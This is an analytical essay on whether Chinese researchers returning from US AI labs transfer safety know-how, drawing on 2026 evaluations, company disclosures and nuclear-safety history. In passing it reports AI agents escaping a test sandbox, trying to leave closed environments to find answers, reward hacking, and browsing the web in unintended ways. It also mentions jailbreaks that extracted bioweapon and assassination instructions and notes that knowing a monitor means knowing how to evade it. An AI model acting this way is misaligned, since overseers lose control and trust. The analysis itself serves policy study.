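Government testers have examined both DeepSeek, which is staffed domestically, and Moonshot, whose founder trained at Carnegie Mellon, but they tested them for different things. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. The main result in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* is a measure of overall ability, which does not show how DeepSeek checked the model before release. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart examined the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3, around the eleven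 days between its launch and the planned release of its weights, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 also broke out of a British testing environment, and Ding and Anderson reported that researchers thought this showed a lack of cybersecurity controls. Both companies did poorly with British testers that year, but the tests were too different to say which did worse.

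Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety, tests models itself instead of relying on what companies disclose. Its first monitoring report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers from several countries, according to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. It tracked four risks: hacking, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. In May 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. By August it was reporting that Concordia AI's risk indices had risen severalfold.

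That split is what one would expect if developers learn mainly from public failures. When a chatbot gives a user a bomb recipe, somebody posts it online and every developer can copy the request into a test, whereas a model that hides its intentions gives users nothing to post. But Concordia's headline trends pool many developers, so they can't show whether those with returnees learned any faster.

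### What changed after someone arrived

Of the three firms with a recently arrived senior returnee, ByteDance has had its returnee the longest, since Wu Yonghui joined in February 2025. Eighteen months later, the company reportedly set up a top-level department for AI data and safety, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). The department is separate from Seed, the model-building division where Wu works. It grew out of a data team that ByteDance formed in 2023, before Wu joined. Its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok.

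ByteDance thus seems to have drawn on its own experience of policing a video app. That experience could help in judging whether a chatbot's answer is abusive, but less in testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Much of the department's work is also data preparation, such as cleaning and quality checks, so it may do less safety work than its name suggests.

Zhou Hao joined Alibaba in January 2026, between the two latest editions of the index, which allows a rough comparison. Alibaba's grade stayed at D− from December to July, while Zhipu's fell from D to D− and DeepSeek's from D to F. Alibaba therefore improved relative to the other two, but this is weak evidence of Zhou's influence, since the institute stopped collecting evidence less than six months after he arrived. It had also added two indicators, for safety incidents and military use, and a new reviewer, any of which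 could have shifted the grades.

Alibaba's later publications are more suggestive. In June its Qwen team published a paper on how to reward coding agents reliably, which concluded that optimising hard against an imperfect goal will inevitably produce reward hacking. In September another Alibaba paper tested whether agents try to leave a closed environment to find answers. According to Colville, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try, and Alibaba's own Qwen3.8 tried too. Zhou, who had led reinforcement learning for Gemini, would know a lot about reward hacking. But any company that trains agents runs into it, and DeepSeek and Zhipu have both reported it. Colville's account of the papers also doesn't mention Zhou.

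Tencent is the firm where it is most tempting to credit a returnee with changing safety practice. According to Ferra.ru's *Tencent назначила бывшего исследователя OpenAI главным по ИИ* (2025), the former OpenAI researcher Yao Shunyu joined in the summer of 2025 and began reporting to Tencent's president when he was promoted that December. When Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November 2026, it said it had limited the model's cybersecurity training to defensive work, and that its own specialists had found no sign of a higher risk that the model would help users break into software. Sunil and Baptista also reported, in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, that Tencent would publish an account of its safety tests along with the weights. They mention nothing comparable for Tencent's earlier models.

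But Tencent was the third of these six developers to take such a step in three months. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because it judged the model very good at exploiting security flaws. During that time, Zhipu evaluated the model with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

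In October Moonshot removed hacking material from the data and exercises it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the model then scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. If the score is the share of tasks completed, the filtering doubled the failures, but the model still completed about four tasks in five. Nobody outside the company has checked the figures.

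Yang Zhilin has run Moonshot from the beginning, so his arrival can't explain a change in late 2026. Moonshot had more recent reasons to act. Kimi K3 had broken out of the British test environment, and in September the company was reviewing its safeguards after researchers got Kimi models to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons.

Ding and Anderson connect the companies' restraint with the Chinese government's draft export controls of 16 October, which would ban exports of some AI hacking tools. But Tencent launched Hy4 nineteen days after the draft came out, and Moonshot announced its model about a week after it, so neither had time to filter its data, train a large model and test the result. They must have decided earlier, perhaps because officials had hinted at what was coming or because the summer's attacks by American companies' agents had alarmed them.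 Brian Tse, who runs Concordia, said in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* that such incidents had helped to push AI up Beijing's list of priorities. The attacks would have alarmed every developer at about the same time, whether or not it employed returnees.

Yao may have had a part in the early decision about what to leave out of Hy4's training, since he was in charge of Tencent's language models at the time. He may have proposed the filtering, improved someone else's proposal, or simply approved it. Tencent is also large enough that his expertise may not reach many parts of the company. In October, Tencent disclosed that agents it used for testing other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it had not intended. Researchers linked those agents to Tencent Cloud and said the agents had sought information from Alibaba's mapping service.

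Yao, Wu, Zhou, Yang and their companies don't seem to have publicly credited any safety practice to experience abroad. Yao warned in Hong Kong about what models would soon be able to do, but in the published quotations he doesn't mention where he learned to test for those capabilities. The lack of such statements is weak evidence that no practices came from abroad, because a researcher who said a new safeguard came from OpenAI would risk a legal complaint from the company.

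### The same practices without a mover

Safety know-how from abroad can reach a Chinese company without anyone changing jobs, and the easiest route is through published documents. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, working with Concordia, published its own strategy for reducing severe risks, along with test results. According to AI Frontiers, the tests build on global best practice. A company can learn the list of risks, the form of a threshold and the design of a test from a document, but it is much harder to learn from one when to distrust a low score.

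Published examples may not be enough to get companies to adopt even the easier safety practices. At a 2024 AI summit in Seoul, companies from several countries pledged to develop safety frameworks. AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the pledge, although American companies had by then published plenty of frameworks to copy. Writing a framework takes little tacit knowledge, so the Chinese companies probably lacked the will to do it.

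Companies can also download tests and code. Zhipu published GLM-5.3's scores on CyberGym, a public collection of software flaws that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built to measure hacking ability. The benchmark includes the tasks and a way to score them, so an engineer in Beijing can run the same test as one in California. But the engineer still has to decide which tools to give the model and how many attempts to allow.

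Training on another model's answers, known as distillation, copies behaviour directly. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek's share was about 150,000 exchanges, under 1%, and concerned logic and alignment, including ways around censorship. These details deserve some caution because they come from Hemisphere Watcher's *China AI Daily Brief* (2026), a machine-written digest of a TechCrunch report. The Chinese side now argues that banning distillation would be an unfair trading practice, according to Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

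A model trained on Claude's answers may learn to refuse what Claude refuses. If the answers include a reply to a nurse who asks which doses are fatal, the new model may copy it quite well. But its developer won't know why Claude answered as it did, or what Claude would have told somebody who only claimed to be a nurse. The developer also doesn't get the separate classifiers that monitor Claude's conversations. A company that wants its model to code better may discard the refusals, since they don't help with coding.

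Conferences and visits should be better at passing on unwritten knowledge because they bring people together. The steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) included Xue Lan of Tsinghua, Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Brian Tse, alongside Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song. The report covers subjects such as how to interrupt a running system and monitor it in use. Agreeing on a text like that helps with what Collins called mismatched salience, because each side finds out what the other considers important, but it doesn't teach either side how to run a test.

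Company visits are closer to how the sapphire physicists learned. In May 2026 a group of American and British specialists visited more than ten companies in nine days, including DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba Cloud. Each visit can have lasted only a few hours, far less time than the physicists had. China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* describes technicians eager to exchange technical knowledge, but also hosts who wanted to make a good impression. An anonymous source told a Beijing newspaper that the Chinese side had more practical experience than its visitors.

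Regulation changes behaviour fastest, and it led two Chinese firms to suspend AI agent features without needing returnees to prompt them. In the summer of 2026, Alibaba took Qwen's agent features offline until it could work out how to comply with new rules on humanlike AI services. ByteDance did the same with Doubao about a week later, according to Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026).

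But a regulator can only pass on know-how about what it asks for. Matt Sheehan, who followed the hundred conference authors, says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that Chinese developers must run a battery of tests on new models and submit the results. He says companies spend the overwhelming majority of their testing time on political and social content. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around the Shanghai AI conference in July, found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own. Years of this work should have given them people who can write thousands of test questions and judge the answers consistently, which would help in testing for other kinds of misuse, but it teaches them nothing about whether an agent behaves differently when it suspects a test.

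Chinese regulators seem to be considering a wider range of risks. Concordia's newsletter reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had raised both loss of control and the use of AI in biology as risks. If the required tests come to cover these risks, every developer will have to learn to run them. Experienced specialists may then be more valuable to their employers, though regulation would be the reason firms changed their safety practice.

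### Why six companies cannot settle it

These explanations predict different patterns. A new regulation or a shocking incident should change practice at all the companies at about the same time. A paper should lead to imitation wherever somebody reads it. A returnee should change practice at one company, only after arriving and in the area that person knows. Most of what happened between August and November 2026 fits a shared cause. Alibaba's work on reward hacking fits a returnee's influence a little better, but it is easy to explain in another way.

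Even a clear difference between the groups would prove little. If the six developers were ranked by safety practice, the four with senior returnees would take the top four places by chance about 7% of the time, since there are 15 ways to choose four companies from six. Among the three companies in the index, Alibaba would rank first by chance one time in three.

The groups also differ in size. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are huge businesses with hundreds of millions of users, long experience of content rules and a lot to lose from a scandal, while DeepSeek and Zhipu are much smaller. If the first three turned out to be more careful, their size could explain it as easily as their returnees. Only Moonshot is both small and led by a returnee, and he came back three years before ChatGPT, too early to have learned current safety practice abroad.

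Researchers also move between Chinese companies. In April 2026 ByteDance reportedly hired Guo Daya, one of DeepSeek's core researchers (Wang, 2026, *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek*). He could have brought anything DeepSeek had worked out for itself, and an outsider might then credit it to ByteDance's veteran from Google.

What firms disclose is consistently a poor guide to what they do. According to Colville, Zhipu has taken down its public list of software flaws identified by GLM-5.3 and says it will report future findings through state databases. This would count in an index as a loss of transparency, though Zhipu may still be looking for flaws as it did before.

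### A study that could do better

A better study would follow individual practices and not overall grades. Researchers could list perhaps twenty, such as repeating harmful requests in tests or keeping a model's reasoning from its graders. For each developer they would record the quarter in which each practice first appeared. They would then collect the work histories of people who joined, using the contributor lists in system cards to see what each person had worked on before. In simplified form:

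Y<sub>fpt</sub> = βM<sub>fpt</sub> + a<sub>ft</sub> + b<sub>pt</sub> + c<sub>fp</sub> + error

Y is 1 if firm f has adopted practice p by quarter t. M is 1 if the firm has hired someone who worked on that practice elsewhere by then. a<sub>ft</sub> controls for anything that raises all of a firm's safety work at once, such as a decision to take safety more seriously. b<sub>pt</sub> controls for anything that spreads one practice to every firm, such as a new paper or regulation, and c<sub>fp</sub> controls for a firm's long-standing strengths in particular practices. β is the extra adoption that remains for practices the new hire had worked on.

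Suppose a company hires someone who used to monitor agents. Over the next year, its share of the listed monitoring practices rises from 20% to 60%, and its share of the other safety practices rises from 20% to 40%. Its monitoring has improved by 20 percentage points more than its other practices. If that difference is only 5 points at companies without such a hire, the estimated effect of the hire is 15 points.

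The company may have hired a monitoring specialist because it had already decided to start monitoring, and the equation can't correct for that. Hires that fell through would help test this. If a specialist accepted a job but could not start because of a visa problem or an exit ban, and the company still adopted the practice on schedule, it did not need that person to do so. The researchers could also check whether hiring a senior person with no safety background has the same apparent effect. If it does, β is measuring something other than safety know-how.

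Tracking twenty practices at six developers over twelve quarters would give 1,440 observations, but having only a handful of relevant arrivals would limit the study. Including moves between Chinese companies, like Guo's, and moves between American ones would add many more arrivals. It would also show whether specialists pass on less know-how when they move between the two countries than when they move within one.

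If a developer has released the weights of successive models, researchers can measure results without relying on company disclosures. They can download versions from before and after a returnee joined and give each version the same harmful requests ten times. This would test only the safeguards trained into the model, not monitoring or release decisions. To study those, researchers would have to interview the company's engineers about who first suggested the practice and what the team had tried before.

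## Whether safety know-how can travel without capability know-how

Even if a study like that clearly showed that hiring specialists from American laboratories made Chinese models safer, governments would still have to weigh that benefit against everything else the specialists know. An engineer who leaves OpenAI for Alibaba remembers how to make training more efficient as well as how to test for misuse, and a visa officer can't admit one kind of knowledge without the other.

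Some skills serve both safety and capability. Training on human preferences made InstructGPT both less toxic and much more useful. To find out the most a model can do, a tester has to give it good tools, clear instructions and several attempts, and a product team does the same to make an agent worth paying for. Stopping a model from cheating on its programming exercises will probably also make it better at programming.

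Other safety skills are easier to separate from capability know-how. Knowing when a bad test result should delay a release, or which alerts are urgent enough to call someone about at night, does little to make a model more capable. But someone who knows what a monitor detects also knows how to avoid it, so a company may have good reason to keep those details from a rival even if they wouldn't improve the rival's models.

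### Arguments about which country will lead

Most of the public debate about Chinese researchers concerns which country will lead in science and technology. Simon (2026) argues for "smart openness" in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, a brief for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank. Under this approach, the United States would stay open by default in education and basic research and restrict access only in clearly defined sensitive fields.

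Simon's best evidence is that 83% of the Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2017 and 2019 were still in the United States in 2023. He thinks broad restrictions would deprive the country of this labour and push China to train more of its own researchers. He also finds little sign that the United States is investing enough to replace the workers it would lose.

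Damien Ma and Matt Sheehan of Carnegie also favour openness. Sheehan followed up a hundred AI researchers and found that most had stayed, which supports the same argument in AI. Zegart and Johnston are more worried, because they see DeepSeek's staff as a sign that China can develop its own talent. They want America to work harder to attract and keep researchers.

If nearly everyone stays, however, few people carry safety know-how to China. A policy that kept every Chinese-born researcher in California would be a great success by these writers' standards, but it would end this transfer completely. Openness might still help through those who do return. Simon notes that they often keep their American ties and counts informal communication among the benefits.

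The case for tighter limits has come largely from Congress. In March 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to six universities, calling the student visa system a "Trojan horse" for Beijing. In its September report, *Fox in the Henhouse*, his committee accused the Defense Department of failing to protect taxpayer-funded research.

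A good argument for this side is that the United States cannot take back a method once a graduate has taught it to a weapons laboratory. Refusing a student is easier to reverse, although the student may have gone elsewhere by then. Because China's government wants civilian research to serve the armed forces, even graduates who would never choose military work may have little control over how others use what they know.

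Simon accepts part of this argument and wants tighter controls on sensitive research with military uses. Both sides therefore need a list of sensitive subjects, and it would be hard to decide whether post-training belongs on it. A rule that stopped researchers from discussing how to make an agent more capable could also stop them from discussing how to make it request approval before spending money.

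### Arguments about safety

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closer to a safety argument in November 2026. He said American laboratories must keep their technological advantage to counter potentially dangerous Chinese uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

A large lead could also make AI safer by letting a developer delay a release without losing its place. If researchers who move to China help Chinese companies catch up, American companies may have less time for caution.

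The size of this effect depends on how companies use their lead. Suppose American companies lead by eight months, about the gap CAISI found for DeepSeek's V4, and would spend a quarter of any lead on extra testing. If movers cut the lead to seven months, the companies would lose about a week of their two months of extra testing. The loss would range from nothing for a company that would spend none of its lead on testing to a month for one that would spend all of it.

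The safety argument for letting people move depends on what Chinese companies would learn anyway. A capability researcher who joined a company like DeepSeek might only save it some months of experiments, but a good safety specialist could show it silent failures that it might never discover on its own. Americans would benefit too, since they can download Chinese models such as Hy4, and a badly behaved agent can attack a computer in any country.

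One safety specialist could therefore be worth more to the world than ten capability researchers, although the company is much more likely to hire the ten. Hiring them would have a fairly predictable effect on the lead but might not improve safety.

A government that cared mainly about safety might try hard to keep its reinforcement-learning experts but worry less about a red-teamer moving to Beijing. Neither country seems to have such a policy. The safety case is also stronger for moves from Chinese companies to American ones, which could extend America's lead and bring it some Chinese safety know-how. China's exit controls block those moves most directly.

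### Sharing nuclear locks with a rival

The United States has helped rivals with safety technology before. A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. American engineers developed the first PALs around 1960, and the Kennedy administration let the Soviet Union learn about them. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States had a selfish reason to help.

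*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines why the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with some countries and withheld it from others. It compares US decisions about the Soviet Union in the early 1960s with later ones about China, Russia and Pakistan.

His explanation is based on how much tacit knowledge the technology required. The early PALs were fairly simple, so American officials could convey the idea without years of contact between scientists. Later safety systems were more complex and more closely tied to the weapon's design. To help with those, scientists had to pass on practical skill without revealing how their own weapons worked. Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* quotes him as saying that long-standing cooperation was "crucial to building the trust for scientists to transfer tacit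 knowledge".

After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian weapons scientists visited each other's laboratories and worked for years on protecting nuclear material. In 1994 the two governments also agreed to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads.

The United States and China began scientific cooperation after their political opening in the early 1970s. Cooperation on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety soon followed, as Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, but it did not reach the weapons laboratories until much later. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the US nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos until 1997, describes the Chinese as latecomers who were eager to learn.

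In the mid-1990s Los Alamos and two other American weapons laboratories, Sandia and Livermore, began exchanges with the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. The scientists worked on tracking nuclear material, among other things, and demonstrated a system for it in Beijing in 1998. But the Clinton administration decided not to share PALs with China, because it feared revealing too much about American weapons. In 1999 a congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the exchanges ended.

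After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan with equipment and training to guard its nuclear weapons, but some American officials feared that sharing permissive action links (PALs) would teach Pakistan too much. Pakistani officials worried that American equipment might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. A Chinese AI company could reasonably have a similar worry if it were offered an American monitoring program.

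Some of the relationships with China survived the end of the official exchanges. From 2014 to 2020, Stanford ran a programme with Chinese experts on dangers such as nuclear and radiological terrorism. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, write that the programme built on long-standing relationships between the two countries' scientists.

In 2016 the United States and China opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing, but rivalry has since derailed official cooperation, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks. Experts still met at the centre for two days in July 2026. Such a short meeting can keep people in touch but leaves little time to practise a skill together.

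Jeffrey Ding's account fits what Collins found in physics laboratories. But it covers only four countries, and their relations with America differed in other ways too. Good political relations could have produced both the scientific contact and the willingness to share. Also, nobody can count the accidents that the shared technology prevented.

### Where AI differs from nuclear locks

Post-training can make a model both safer and more powerful, so a country that helps a rival with post-training may be unable to help with safety alone. By contrast, a permissive action link (PAL), a lock on a nuclear weapon, makes the weapon harder to misuse without making it more powerful.

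Nuclear power is closer to AI in this respect. The American company Westinghouse sold China its AP1000 reactors, which can cool themselves without outside power for several days after an accident. Yanliang Pan's short history of US–China nuclear diplomacy shows a power station in Shandong where AP1000s are already running and China is building its own version, the CAP1000. The same deal gave China a safer reactor and the ability to build more of them. American electricity customers had little reason to mind, whereas American AI companies compete directly with Chinese ones.

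Nuclear scientists also had more time to build working relationships. These could take ten years to develop and still be useful, because the basic design of a warhead changes slowly. Tests of AI models go out of date much faster. A friendship formed in 2026 might still be useful in 2036, but hardly any of the test procedures the friends discussed would be.

Governments controlled the weapons laboratories on both sides and could order them to cooperate. Most frontier AI models belong to companies, whose staff need their employer's agreement to cooperate, as well as any government approval. A company might refuse to share a safety method because the method gives its product an advantage.

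In one respect, though, safety work is easier to share in AI than in nuclear weapons. Researchers in both countries can download the same open-weight model and look for its faults together, whereas a nuclear laboratory could not send a warhead to a rival for inspection.

### Working together without changing jobs

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall and co-authors, compares the risks of rivals cooperating in four areas of safety research: ways to verify claims about AI systems, shared protocols, technical infrastructure and evaluations. It considers whether cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities generally, help the rival in particular, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by planting a flaw in shared software. It concludes that verification and protocols seem the most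 suitable areas.

A shared protocol conveys very little tacit knowledge. Both sides might follow an instruction to repeat every harmful request ten times without learning to recognise when a model is about to stop refusing. Working on verification could convey more, because engineers would have to build and test the tools together. They would mostly learn how to check another developer's claims, such as how much computing power it used, and less about how to find dangerous behaviour in a model.

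Sharing evaluations would pass on more of the know-how that companies need, but at greater risk. A good test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon contains questions and correct answers that would themselves be dangerous. People who learn to draw out a model's full ability can also use that skill to build better agents.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that it may be safer to avoid technical topics and discuss risk-management protocols or incident reporting. That would protect America's capability know-how but leave out most of what people cannot learn by reading. But RAND also uses the history of PALs to argue that earlier contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. If the two sides now discuss only procedures, their engineers may not know each other well enough to help when a technical problem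 becomes urgent.

Visiting posts should convey more tacit knowledge than any other alternative to changing jobs. A Chinese tester who spent three months on OpenAI's red team could learn a great deal, but would also see things that OpenAI wants to keep from its rivals. A government testing institute would be a better host, because a tester from Zhipu could join one in Singapore and learn how its staff attack models without learning how OpenAI trains them. The tester would then return to a job where those skills were useful.

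That arrangement would avoid the need for an American visa, but the visiting tester might still need permission to leave China. It would work only if the institute's own testers were good enough to learn from, and even then the visitor would learn little about release decisions.

A joint testing exercise could be shorter and expose less. For example, a Chinese team and a British team could each attack the same open-weight model for a week, compare findings, and then work side by side for a second week. Each team would see which failures it had missed and could ask how the other had found them.

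Organisers could also measure what the teams learned from each other by training hidden faults into a small model, so that they knew the right answers. Suppose the Chinese team found 12 of 40 faults alone and, after the joint week, 26 of 40 in a new model with equally difficult faults. If a similar team that practised alone for the same time improved from 12 to 17, about nine of the 14 extra faults would be due to working with the other team. Planted faults would give AI testers a clear measure of success, as the Glasgow physicists had.

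Participants in a joint testing exercise should learn a fair amount about finding faults, but almost nothing about fixing them in a frontier model or running a company's monitoring. Testing institutes in Singapore, Japan, Britain and several other places have already run joint exercises, although without China.

### The dialogue between the two governments

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the American and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States in September 2026. Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led the dialogue.

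When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to continue the dialogue. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

The next round was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. A news search found no report of it and could not confirm whether it took place. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions. The leaders' summit does not show that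 the planned AI round went ahead.

Before the summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This part of the plan is closest to safety know-how. If trade officials exchange documents, the companies will learn little that they couldn't have read already. The people who run the tests may find out why a procedure that looks sensible on paper keeps giving the wrong answer, provided they attend and have time to ask questions.

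Outside experts had lower expectations. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported that those who spoke to VOA expected the governments to arrange a way to notify each other of incidents, but not to cooperate on technology. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need rules that make their own companies report serious incidents. They would also probably need technical staff to run the channel.

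The alerts would carry almost no tacit knowledge. The recipient of a message that an American agent has broken into a Chinese server would learn what to look for that day, but not how to stop the next break-in. 玉渊谭天, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that an incident channel would also build up a record of cases, without which nobody can learn how the risks are changing. Such a record would be more useful than the alerts, especially if it included incidents that safeguards had stopped.

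Engineers would learn still more if those who investigated an incident could go through the logs with colleagues from the other country. The investigators could explain which warning they noticed first and why they had ignored it earlier. But the logs might also show how the developer trains its agents, so the developer would have to remove sensitive details first and could easily remove useful ones too.

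In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The governments could agree on required tests without sending engineers abroad, but a company that had never run one of those tests would still need help from somebody who had.
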